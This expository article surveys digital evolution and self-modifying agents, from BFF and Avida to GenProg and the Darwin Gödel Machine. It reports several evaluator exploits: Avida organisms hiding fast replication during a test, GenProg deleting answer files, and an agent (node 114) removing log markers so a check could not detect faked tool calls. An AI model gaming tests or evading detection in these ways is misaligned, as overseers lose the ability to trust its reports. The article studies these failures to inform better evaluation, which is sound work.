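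| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes it easier to set the two pointers 64 places apart, so that they point to the same position in the two programs, as exact copying requires. These figures come mainly from a dialect of BFF with a single copy instruction, not the 2024 version, although other dialects gave very similar results.

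Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators. This seems right, but the comparison favors random sampling more than it appears to. The last two rows of the table incorporate human knowledge of what a replicator needs. Sampling also replaces the entire program each time, whereas before a takeover, each interaction in BFF changes only about 1 or 2% of the bytes.

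They also ran a closer comparison, in which every byte had a 1 in 100 chance of changing at each step. Mutation without interactions then needed about 440 million programs with uniform bytes and 19 million with BFF's own byte frequencies, compared with 5 million for BFF itself. It needed fewer programs than BFF only with the hand-tuned mixtures, which took 4.1 million and just under 1 million. So the interactions do help the search, apparently in part by enriching the soup with instructions.

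### Appearing and taking over

Random sampling finds replicators, but they can't take over a soup because each program is tested on its own and has nothing to overwrite. Knierim and colleagues also separated a replicator's first appearance from its takeover within the soup by limiting how copied pieces could combine.

A merger here means the copying of two or more adjacent bytes that had never been copied together. Merged pieces can later merge with others, so a string's history forms a tree. The tree's depth reflects how many rounds of merging went into the string, and its width is the number of distinct pieces. The simulator cancelled any interaction that would have produced a merger beyond a set depth or width, and returned both programs unchanged.

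Previous work had suggested that such limits prevent replicators from emerging. With the new test, replicators still appeared, and a limit as low as two slowed their emergence only somewhat. They appeared even when the simulator blocked all copying and programs could alter bytes only by adding or subtracting one, though this took far longer. The limits on merging did prevent replicators from taking over. The reason isn't settled, but a replicator assembled from several pieces may perform a forbidden merger when it first copies itself whole, in which case the rule cancels the copying it needs to spread.

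At a rate of one replicator per 29 million random strings, fewer than one in 200 soups of 131,072 programs would contain a replicator at the start, but a system that tests billions of strings would routinely find them. A soup of that size would reach BFF's average of 5 million tested programs in under 40 epochs, yet in most of the 2024 runs no replicator had taken over after 16,000 epochs. The two studies used different dialects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many replicators appear and vanish unnoticed.

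To spread, a replicator needs other programs it can overwrite, and its copies have to work next to whatever programs they meet. BFF's designers supplied much of this, although no one designed the replicators themselves. The language has an instruction that copies a byte, and every program can write over its partner, which Tierra's memory protection prevented.

How fast a replicator spreads also depends on which programs can meet. When any program can meet any other, a successful replicator typically fills half of a soup of $n$ programs in about $\log n$ epochs. On a square grid where programs meet only near neighbours, the time grows with $\sqrt{n}$. This slower spread lets different replicators coexist and compete.

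### Adding a task to the soup

The programs in BFF had no task. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added one to a soup of more than 500,000 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor. The soup had 32 separate regions, each with its own polynomial for programs to calculate. In every epoch, a program that gave the right answers for three inputs was always selected for interaction, while one that failed had a 30% chance of selection. The system never copied a program for passing, so a program still needed code that copied it into its partner's memory.

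Replicators arose from random bytes here as well. The first kind to spread was a long chain of instructions that loaded two bytes and pushed them into the partner's half of the memory. The chain filled all 32 bytes, leaving no room for arithmetic. As these replicators spread, the number of tasks solved fell because they overwrote programs that could solve tasks but could not copy themselves. The scoring worked as intended, but it controlled only how often a program got a chance to interact.

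Performance recovered when a more compact replicator took over. It used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so it needed only a few bytes to copy itself and could use the rest of its program for task-solving code. Compact replicators also survive mutation better, so the change happened even without the task, but more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instructions from the language, a compact replicator that copied single bytes in a loop evolved instead. Without the task, this version had not fully replaced the long chains after ten million epochs.

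In a further experiment, a program's chance of interacting fell with the number of steps it took to solve its task. Programs evolved that could distinguish the test from an interaction and ran less of their code during the test.

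## EURISKO and genetic programming: self-credit, cloning and protective code

Most systems that evolve programs start with a task rather than a soup. Like the ten-line loop, they generate candidates, score them and keep the good ones. Several years before Tierra, such systems had already produced candidates that succeeded for reasons other than doing the task well.

### A heuristic that took credit for discoveries

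EURISKO was a discovery program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. It started with concepts from a field, such as number theory, and with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding new concepts and conjectures. The program stored each heuristic as a concept too, so heuristics could examine, alter and create other heuristics (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*).

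EURISKO's concepts had scores between 0 and 1000. The entry for the energy gun, a weapon in a space-war game, had two. One rated energy guns in battle, and it fell from 500 to 100 as simulated ships with heavy armour proved immune to them. The other rated the concept's usefulness to EURISKO itself, and it fell from 500 to 400 after a search for analogies with other weapons found nothing useful. This second kind of score reflected, among other things, how little computing time a concept had wasted and how many changes to it had been fruitful.

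When several heuristics suited a task, EURISKO preferred those with higher "worth" scores, other things being equal. Success could also lead to offspring, because one heuristic recommended generalising any operator with a long record of successful use. In one case, this led EURISKO to make a variant of a heuristic called H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The variant was useless, and EURISKO deleted it.

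One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement and at first could not see what it was doing so well. It turned out that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. (LessWrong's article on EURISKO has the heuristic naming itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, but Lenat's own account refers to conjectures.)

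Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

H59 copied only its name, and Lenat mentions no offspring. Its high worth would have made EURISKO favour it, but EURISKO would have equally favoured a heuristic that had legitimately earned a worth of 999. H59 therefore gained only through its score, which makes it an evaluator exploit and not a replicator. It differs from a program that reads the answers to its test, because the conjectures credited to it really did have high worth by EURISKO's standards. Better tests of the conjectures would not have exposed H59, because the false information was in the record of what had found them.

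Another heuristic was to delete every heuristic that the machine had created, and EURISKO happened to choose that same heuristic as one of the first to delete.

EURISKO's best-known success also relied on loopholes. Its fleets won a national tournament of a space-war game in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This was not cheating, because Lenat's goal was to win the tournament, but the same ships would have been evaluator exploits if he had wanted designs for a real navy.

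Lenat also did much of the selecting himself. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He estimated his own share of the credit for the tournament win at about 60%. EURISKO is therefore poor evidence of what self-crediting heuristics would do if left alone for long. H59's nearly perfect score also made it easy to notice, and a heuristic that credited itself with one conjecture in ten might have lasted longer.

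### Programs that write their own offspring

Genetic programming evolves programs by breeding from those that score well. The designers normally write the procedures that make the children, such as random mutation and crossover, which combines pieces of two parents. *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language* (Spector and Robinson, 2002) describes autoconstructive evolution, in which the evolving programs make their own children. Push treats code as a type of data, so a program can take its own code, change it and leave the result as a child.

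Their first such system, Pushpop, started from random programs and imposed no mutation. While solving the problem, each program also produced a potential child for every test case. Tournaments based on test performance then determined which programs' children entered the next generation.

*Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) explains why exact copying is fatal to an autoconstructive system. If a program performs reasonably well and makes only exact copies of itself, its descendants rapidly fill the population. Evolution then stops, because none of them can produce anything new. In Tierra, random errors would have kept changing the copies. The designers of an autoconstructive system could add mutation too, but programs would then be under no pressure to evolve good ways of varying their children, which is the purpose of autoconstruction.

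A cloner has an advantage even over programs that score just as well. Most changes to a working program make it worse, so a program that varies its children loses many of them at the next test, while a cloner's children all perform as it did. In the formula $w = nvr$ from the first section, cloning raises the share of children that work. The program's own code copies the whole program, including the copying code, and this gives it more surviving offspring without raising its score. It still needs a decent score for the system to pick it as a parent.

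Spector's systems therefore banned clones, much as Fontana and Buss banned copying in their artificial chemistry. The early systems discarded any clone or replaced it with a new random program. But the ban did not cover a child that differed from its parent by a single instruction. *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (Spector, 2010) describes Pushpop's rule as prohibiting exact clones and permitting near-clones.

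He also gives an example from a later system, AutoPush, in which one program's children consisted of the parent's entire code with one random instruction added at the front. This satisfies the ban while passing on nearly everything. Six generations later, a descendant was adding a random instruction to each of its two halves, and one generation after that the lineage produced a program that correctly computed $y = x^3 - 2x^2 - x$. In the Pushpop populations that adapted, however, mothers and daughters typically differed by more than near-clones do.

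AutoPush also blocked children identical to an ancestor or a potential sibling, and births in lineages where each generation differed from the last by a constant amount. The second rule clearly applies to a program that adds exactly one instruction each generation. If applied strictly from the first generation, it might also have blocked the ancestor of the successful program.

AutoDoG, the 2016 system of Spector and colleagues, tests how a candidate reproduces before letting it into the population:

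1. The system runs the candidate to make temporary children, using the candidate itself as the second parent.
2. The children must differ from the candidate and from one another, and some must differ from the candidate by different amounts.
3. If the candidate fails, the system generates a random program and tests that instead. If the random program fails too, an empty one takes its place.

Children still tended to differ little from their parents. In the one successful run that Spector and colleagues plotted, half of the children were within 20 edits of their parent and a quarter were within five, although genomes could contain 800 genes and each gene counted as three parts. The penalty for failing the test also had an unexpected benefit in generation 91, when the random replacement for a failed candidate became the ancestor of the lineage that solved the problem. The problem was to replace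 the spaces in a text with line breaks and count the other characters. AutoDoG solved it in 5–10% of runs, while ordinary genetic programming in Push could reach about 95%, according to the conference slides for *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (2016).

The AutoDoG test may have a loophole because it checks what a candidate does when both parents are the same, while real reproduction usually involves two different parents. AutoDoG's language includes an instruction that checks whether two genomes are equal, so a program could vary its children when the genomes match and clone itself when they don't. The clone would then pass the test as its parent had, because the test doesn't compare a candidate with its actual parent. Spector and colleagues describe no such program, but behaviour that depends on the test can evolve, as it did in the soup of Cicala and colleagues.

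### Code that protects its carrier

During the same AutoDoG run, some genomes grew to the 800-gene limit and stayed there for about 50 generations, apparently because some programs consistently wrote children longer than themselves. Programs also grow in ordinary genetic programming, where they have no control over how the system makes their children. They often grow much faster than their scores improve, a problem called bloat. Much of the extra code is inert, such as an instruction to add zero or a branch that never runs.

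Inert code can't raise a score, but it can protect the code that earns one. Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf made this argument in the mid-1990s. Crossover replaces a piece of one program with a piece of another, and the result usually fails if the replaced piece was doing something. Suppose a program has $E$ working instructions and $N$ inert ones, and crossover strikes once, at a random point. If a strike on working code ruins the child with probability $d$, the share of children that still work is

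$$v = 1 - d\,\frac{E}{E+N}.$$

If a program has 20 working instructions and no inert code, and $d = 0.75$, a quarter of its children work. With 60 inert instructions added, only a quarter of strikes hit working code, so about 81% of the children work. The padded program has the same score as the bare one but leaves 3.25 times as many working children. If those children inherit the padding intact, a padded type that starts as 1% of the population will make up more than half of it after four generations. Further padding helps less, and doubling the padded program's length to 160 instructions would add only another 12% to its number of working children.

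In genetic programming, the system does all the copying, and it copies inert code along with everything else. Inert code can spread without raising a program's score because it affects how many of the program's children survive crossover. It isn't a parasite, since it uses no other program's copying code and its carrier benefits from it. The burden falls on the designers, who must supply the extra memory and processing time.

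The protection from padding depends on how the damage occurs. The formula assumes one change per child, however long the program is. If every instruction instead has the same small chance $\mu$ of changing, the share of working children is about $(1 - d\mu)^E$. $N$ drops out, so padding offers no protection, and a program can become safer only by needing fewer working instructions. Cicala and colleagues measured this kind of advantage by changing one, four or eight bytes in their replicators. Those that used the block-copying instruction kept working most often, followed by the single-byte loops and then the long chains.

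Growth has other possible causes. One, which also requires inert code, is an asymmetry in crossover. If a program contains a stretch of ten inert instructions, crossover can safely remove at most ten from it but can insert a piece of any length. The surviving children will therefore tend to be longer than their parents, even if the inert code offers no protection.

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli instead attributed program growth to the number of programs available at each length. Eight kinds of inert instruction give eight ways to pad the end of a program with one instruction and 64 ways to pad it with two. As a result, long programs with a given score far outnumber short ones. Once scores stop improving, a random search among programs with equal scores will drift towards longer ones.

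Programs may grow even without inert code. When crossover swaps pieces between two parents, one child gains exactly what the other loses, so the average length stays the same. But repeated swapping creates many very short programs that cannot do the task. Selection removes them, which raises the average length of the remaining programs.

In experiments published in 2000, Sean Luke stopped one kind of inert code from spreading, and the programs grew more. He concluded that inert code was largely a symptom of growth. This is strong evidence that protection isn't the main cause of bloat, but inert code still protects a program whenever damage per child doesn't increase with length, because it absorbs some of the damage. Giving every instruction its own chance of mutation would help to separate the explanations, since it would remove the benefit of padding without changing the number of possible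 long programs.

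## Avida, GenProg and simulated creatures: exploiting the test

Inert code protects a program from damage by crossover. In Avida, a system that grew out of Tierra, self-copying programs evolved protection against a test an experimenter was using to remove them.

### How Avida works

In 1992 the physicist Chris Adami tried to get Tierra's programs to evolve arithmetic. When a program's output was the sum of two of its inputs, he gave it extra processor time, which it could use to copy itself. The programs evolved to do some simple tasks, but Adami found Tierra limiting. In 1993 he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began building a replacement, which Ofria and Wilke describe in *Avida*.

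An organism in Avida is a program, typically of 50 to 1,000 instructions, with its own virtual processor and memory. It reserves memory, copies itself and divides much as Tierra's programs do. Mutations occur because the copy instruction sometimes writes a random instruction instead of the right one. The world has a fixed number of cells, each with room for one organism. A newborn usually lands in an occupied cell and replaces the organism there, so organisms compete for space and fast copiers tend to win. Organisms normally can't read or write one another's code, which rules out the kind of parasites that evolved in Tierra.

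Organisms can also take in numbers, calculate with them and output the results. By default, Avida gives organisms a faster processor for performing any of nine logic operations, such as comparing two numbers bit by bit. It checks only whether the output is correct for the inputs, not how the organism produced it. Avida adjusts the speed only when an organism divides, so the tasks it performs in one reproductive cycle speed up its own next cycle and its child's first. If rewards took effect at once, mutants that performed tasks but never divided could take up all the processor time and stop reproduction.

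Avida therefore combines natural selection with the designers' preferences. It doesn't use a score to choose parents, but the designers choose which calculations make an organism copy itself faster. These rewards strongly affect what evolves. Ofria and Wilke report that the bit-by-bit comparison evolved in none of 50 populations when Avida rewarded only that task, and in 23 of 50 when it also rewarded eight simpler ones.

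### Organisms that "played dead"

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve when mutations are frequent. An organism can then do well by copying itself quickly, or by being robust, so that mutations harm fewer of its offspring. He wanted to see the effect of robustness alone, so he tried to stop the organisms from getting faster. Lehman and colleagues relate that he set Avida to pause at every mutation and run the mutant alone in a separate test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. Avida deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the others in the population.

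In *Digital Evolution* (2003), the biologist Richard Lenski describes another experiment with this kind of filter, which tests each new mutation and allows or blocks it according to its effect on fitness.

Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually discovered that the test environment gave every organism the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they seemed slow in the test and survived it. In the population, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

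This required no foresight. Two mutants might each gain a useful task. One performs it on any input, so the filter deletes it. The other survives because a quirk makes the task fail on the test's numbers. Over many generations, the filter removes every improvement except those that happen not to show up in the test.

It is not entirely clear what the organisms did in the test. Lehman and colleagues write that they appeared not to replicate, while Discover (2005), which interviewed Ofria, reports that they stopped processing numbers. An organism that only skipped its tasks would look like an ordinary slow copier, but one that made no copy would look dead, because Avida's test environment stops running any program that has not reproduced within a time limit. A rule that mutants must reproduce in the test would therefore catch only organisms that stopped copying. Ofria's filter had no such rule,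 and probably couldn't have, because studying robustness to harmful mutations required keeping them in the population.

The trait of stopping in the test was an unintended replicator as well as a way of cheating. A truly slow mutant also passes the filter, but it leaves fewer copies afterwards. The trait spread because it kept its fast-copying carriers in the population.

### Why random inputs were not enough

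Ofria first repaired the test by drawing its inputs from the same random distribution used in the population. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Some tasks sped up replication, and the organisms now performed them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survived, it could replicate quickly later.

A simple model shows why this works. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability $q$ on each occasion, and Avida deletes it if it does so during the test. It passes with probability $1-q$ and then runs fast with probability $q$. The chance of both is

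$$q(1-q).$$

This chance is zero for an organism that never performs the task, because it gains nothing, and for one that always performs it, because it never survives. The slope, $1-2q$, is zero at $q = 1/2$, where the chance reaches its maximum of one quarter.

Repeating the test would reduce the problem but not remove it. If an organism has to look slow in $k$ independent tests, the chance becomes $q(1-q)^k$, which is highest at $q = 1/(k+1)$. Nine tests would lower the maximum from 25% to about 4%, and the most successful organisms would perform the task one time in ten.

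Both formulas follow one organism through one round of testing. Whether random performance pays over many generations also depends on how often the tests happen. Avida tested only mutants, so exact copies of a survivor went unexamined. Let $U$ be the share of children that carry a mutation, and let $b$ be the gain in speed from the task, with $b = 1$ if the speed doubles. If average speed rises in proportion to $q$, an organism leaves roughly

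$$(1+bq)(1-Uq)$$

times as many surviving children as one that never performs the task. This can exceed 1 only if $b$ is greater than $U$. Take an organism that performs a speed-doubling task half the time. If one child in ten carries a mutation, it leaves about 1.43 times as many surviving children as its rival, but if every child does, it leaves only 0.75 times as many. At the high mutation rates that interested Ofria, then, a task probably had to more than double an organism's speed before random performance was worthwhile.

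Ofria's final fix dropped the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each lineage in the population itself, and eliminated any running organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because organisms could no longer speed up where their replication wasn't measured. The drawback, which is harmless in Avida, is that every organism has to enter the population before anyone can judge it.

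*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) treats the episode as a real case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well under test and shows its real aims only when it no longer matters whether people find out. Muehlhauser's own definition requires a system to learn to detect a test and hide unwanted behaviour during it. The organisms that responded to the fixed inputs fit this fairly well, but those that performed tasks at random do not, because they detected nothing and behaved the same way in the test and outside it. The case is also weaker support for Bostrom's argument, in which the AI works out in advance that good behaviour will get it released, because no Avida organism reasoned at all. Mutations and a filter were still enough to produce much the same result for Ofria.

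Neither Discover nor Lehman and colleagues report the number of runs or any organism's code, so their accounts don't show how readily this behaviour evolves.

### GenProg and the tests it passed

Under artificial selection, a candidate can exploit a test without being able to copy itself. GenProg, a program-repair tool from 2009, produced many examples. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg uses genetic programming to modify the program, scores each version by the number of tests it passes, and stops when one passes them all.

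Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective by GenProg's creators, note that it is always possible to construct a program that passes a given set of tests but fails unwritten requirements. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, reports that more tests produced a better repair. Checking that the output contained every number in the input would have excluded the empty list.

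Other exploits relied on the software around the tests. One experiment limited each candidate's processor time to stop runaway programs. GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would catch them. In another case, two pieces of test software interpreted exit codes differently, and a crash counted as a pass. GenProg then produced a program that always crashed. For any test, Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it.

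It isn't always obvious whether a repair of this kind is an exploit, because that depends on what the designers wanted, as it did with EURISKO's fleets. GenProg once had to fix a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST, the request that browsers use to send data. None of the five tests of normal behaviour used POST, so GenProg removed it. With a sixth test added, it found a high-quality repair. But removing a feature does close the hole, and an operator under attack might accept that for a while. Le Goues and colleagues recall replaying 12,000 old requests to a server after GenProg repaired a similar hole. Some repairs disabled part of a text-replacement function, yet the share of requests whose results changed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

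Researchers now often check repairs against tests withheld from the repair tool. Tests still guide most automated repair, including repair by newer machine-learning systems. Automated AI research systems have exploited their evaluators in similar ways.

### The program that deleted the answers

One GenProg exploit raised the scores of other programs as well as the one responsible. Lehman and colleagues trace it to the work in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010). The evaluator compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which it kept in text files. After several generations, many plainly broken programs suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the files of correct output when it ran, so the evaluator had nothing to compare against and gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers.

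Once a candidate alters files that the evaluator uses, every later score also depends on that change. The call `evaluate(child)` in the ten-line loop from the first section doesn't show this dependence. The fault is hard to find because a candidate with a perfect score will usually be a broken program with no exploit in its code. Deleting the candidate that made the change, and even all its descendants, would not correct the scores, because it would not restore the files.

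The effect on selection depends on how the pipeline stores its scores. If it rescores every candidate in each generation, they all tie and the pipeline chooses parents at random. If it keeps old scores in an archive, the outcome is worse, because a program that legitimately scored 90% before the deletion now ranks below every broken program scored afterwards. The pipeline will then breed from the broken programs until somebody notices the problem.

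The program that deleted the files gained no advantage over its contemporaries, because they all got the same perfect score. The deletion exploited the evaluator, but it would not make the deleting code spread faster than other code. In a pipeline that runs all its candidates against one copy of the tests, however, a single candidate can still spoil the scores of thousands by running once. Giving each candidate a fresh copy of the answer files would confine the damage to its own score. A candidate that deleted its own copy would still get full marks until someone changed the evaluator to treat missing files as a failure.

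Candidates can also gain by damaging their rivals. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, made a move extremely far from the others. Its opponents' programs enlarged their boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. Selection did favour this behaviour, because the move won the game for the network that made it.

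### Creatures that fell over

Karl Sims's simulated creatures of 1994 had bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks that controlled their joints, and the bodies and networks evolved together. For movement on land, the score was a creature's average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like crawling, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep going. He fixed the test by letting each creature settle under gravity before scoring began, so that it could not earn points from the energy stored in its starting position.

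Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about seven centimetres. In some runs, however, tall towers evolved that scored well without moving. Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, so that a tower could no longer score well by standing still. Some of the new creatures, which consisted of a heavy head on a long thin pole, scored almost ten times better. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

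Fixing the first exploit led to this second one. A score based on how far the centre of gravity rose above its starting point would have given the tower nothing and the toppling pole very little. However, it might have rewarded a creature that started folded up and then stood.

Sometimes the simulator was at fault. Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the physics calculations built up and pushed them along at unrealistic speeds. He fixed the calculations, and more realistic ways of moving then evolved. William Punch worked with a group of physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the search found another physically impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

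A test can also contain a pattern its designers didn't intend. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, by trial and error, which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters changed the edible objects in every generation so that evolution couldn't build in the answers, but they always alternated food and poison. Evolution produced networks with almost no connections that ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

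Randomising the test worked completely here but only partly for Ofria, probably because the two tests measured different things. The food test rewarded correct choices, and a network that ignores the objects is right only about half the time when their order is random. Ofria's filter checked that an organism did not replicate faster, so an organism could pass by replicating slowly on one occasion. A candidate that shows an unwanted behaviour only occasionally can pass a test for that behaviour.

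### Thirty-two anecdotes from ninety

Most of these cases come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, who asked for stories on digital-evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" selection. The people behind each selected submission became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Some also match earlier records: Discover published Ofria's story 13 years earlier, and Weimer's 2013 slides mention the empty list, the sleeping programs and the deleted file, though not how deleting the file affected the other candidates. Because these records come from the same researchers, they show that the stories have stayed fairly consistent but not that anyone has repeated the results.

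The collection is strong evidence that such exploits happen. Its cases come from different laboratories, programming languages and decades, and in most of them the researchers found the cause and could change it. Many of the cases show that competent programmers can write tests that can be exploited in this way.

The collection cannot show how often exploits occur. The editors chose 32 of 90 submissions, but nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened, and researchers with a good story were more likely to reply. Not all 32 anecdotes are about exploits, either. Two of the collection's four categories cover resemblances to biology and legitimate solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected, such as a simulated six-legged robot that walked on its elbows when its feet were not allowed to touch the ground.

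There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers usually fix a faulty test, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. The scientific literature therefore contains fewer exploits than researchers encounter. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but their combined experience supports the claim better than the anecdotes do.

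They propose surveying researchers to measure how often surprises occur. To measure the rate of exploits, a survey would also have to ask how many runs went as planned and how closely anyone examined the winners. Krcah found his toppling creatures because their scores were suspiciously high and he watched them move. Researchers might never have investigated an exploit that raised a score by a few per cent, and a survey that relies on their memory would miss it.

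## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors: archives of self-modifying agents

Spector's autoconstructive programs wrote their own offspring without understanding the code they were changing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model plans and writes each change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name partly from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Because such proofs can't be obtained in practice, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used benchmark tests instead. They also kept an archive of many agents rather than a single program. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes their system as the first practical one to combine self-modifying code with a population in this way.

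Each agent is Python code that calls a language model whose weights never change. The first agent had only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole.

### How one agent produces the next

Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, chooses one improvement, and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
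3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents get a further 140 on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects.
5. If the child runs and can still edit a codebase, it enters the archive. If not, the system discards it.

Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of tasks that agent $i$ solves, and $n_i$ the number of its children that can edit code. The system draws agent $i$ with a probability proportional to

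$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

A childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has about 0.047. Ten working children would cut the better agent's weight to 0.045, and the system would then be slightly more likely to select the weaker one as a parent. Agents with perfect scores can't become parents.

Every working child enters the archive and stays there, whatever its score. In the formula $w = nvr$ from the first section, $r$ is therefore 1, and the score affects only $n$, the number of times the system picks an agent. The other factor, $v$, is the share of children that work. About 51% of the agents generated in the main SWE-bench run could edit code, compared with only 32.5% when the first agent made all the edits.

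Zhang and colleagues call the second factor in the selection formula a novelty bonus, but it is based on the number of children an agent has, regardless of whether they differ from it. If an agent makes a trivial edit and the child gets the same score, the parent's weight halves, but the child starts with full weight, so their combined weight is 1.5 times the parent's original weight. Any child that matches its parent's score has this effect, and a trivial edit is a safer way to produce one than an ambitious edit that may break something. Unlike Spector's systems, the Darwin machine's published algorithm has no rules against clones, though each modification is meant to add a new feature, which makes near-copies less likely.

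### Gains and comparison runs

Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
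| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive seems to matter most. The best SWE-bench agent descends from two agents that scored below their parents. A system that bred only from the current best agent would probably have abandoned that line.

The SWE-bench figures seem to come from a single run of each version, which is understandable because the full system's run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, so they also used less computing. The Polyglot result is more reliable because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

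The model that proposes improvements receives the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so answers could leak into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, a gain that memorised SWE-bench answers could not explain. However, the agent evolved on Polyglot beat the first agent by only about one percentage point when both used a different language model from the one used during evolution.

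One early child gained a tool that replaces a chosen piece of text instead of the whole file, and many later agents built on it. The tool helps an agent solve tasks, but it also helps the agent write working children. It is therefore unclear from the tool's spread alone how much was due to higher scores and how much to better copying.

### An agent that defeated an honesty measure

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations with a different goal. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote a tool call and its results as plain text without using the tool, then reported that all tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code log every real tool call with special markers. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

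One agent, node 96, reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another, node 114, scored a perfect 2 after only two edits in its lineage. Despite instructions not to change the markers, the second edit removed them from the log, so the check could no longer detect whether the model was still making up results.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it. But the agents could still edit the code that produced the markers, and the evaluator counted missing evidence as a pass, as GenProg's did when the answer files were deleted. EURISKO's H59 also succeeded by altering the record behind its score.

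Zhang and colleagues don't say how they first noticed node 114, though a perfect score after two edits would stand out. Because the archive records each agent's parent and the code change between them, they could identify the edit responsible and find any descendants that carried it. Unlike Ofria's lineage tracking in Avida, which removed organisms automatically, the archive helps only if somebody reads the changes.

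Node 114 is an evaluator exploit, not a replicator, because removing the markers could help it reproduce only by raising its score. It may not have reproduced at all if the rule that bars perfect scorers from becoming parents also applied in this experiment.

### Which parts an agent can change

In the original system, an agent can rewrite its own prompts, tools and workflow. It can't change the language model, the step that proposes improvements, the benchmark, or the rules for maintaining the archive and selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues kept those rules fixed because their computing budget was limited, but note that a coding agent could in principle edit them too.

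*Hyperagents*, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine by an overlapping team, lets agents rewrite the step that proposes improvements. Each agent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that writes new agents, and it can edit both. In the main experiments, the evaluator, the tasks, the language model and parent selection stay fixed, partly to prevent agents from gaming their evaluation.

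In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the newest agent in the archive choose the next parents with its own code. The first agent chose at random, but later agents could rewrite the selection rule. In all five runs, they soon replaced random selection with rules that balanced choosing high-scoring agents against choosing neglected ones. Some later rules also gave a bonus to recently added agents. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the hand-written formula, but the differences were not statistically significant.

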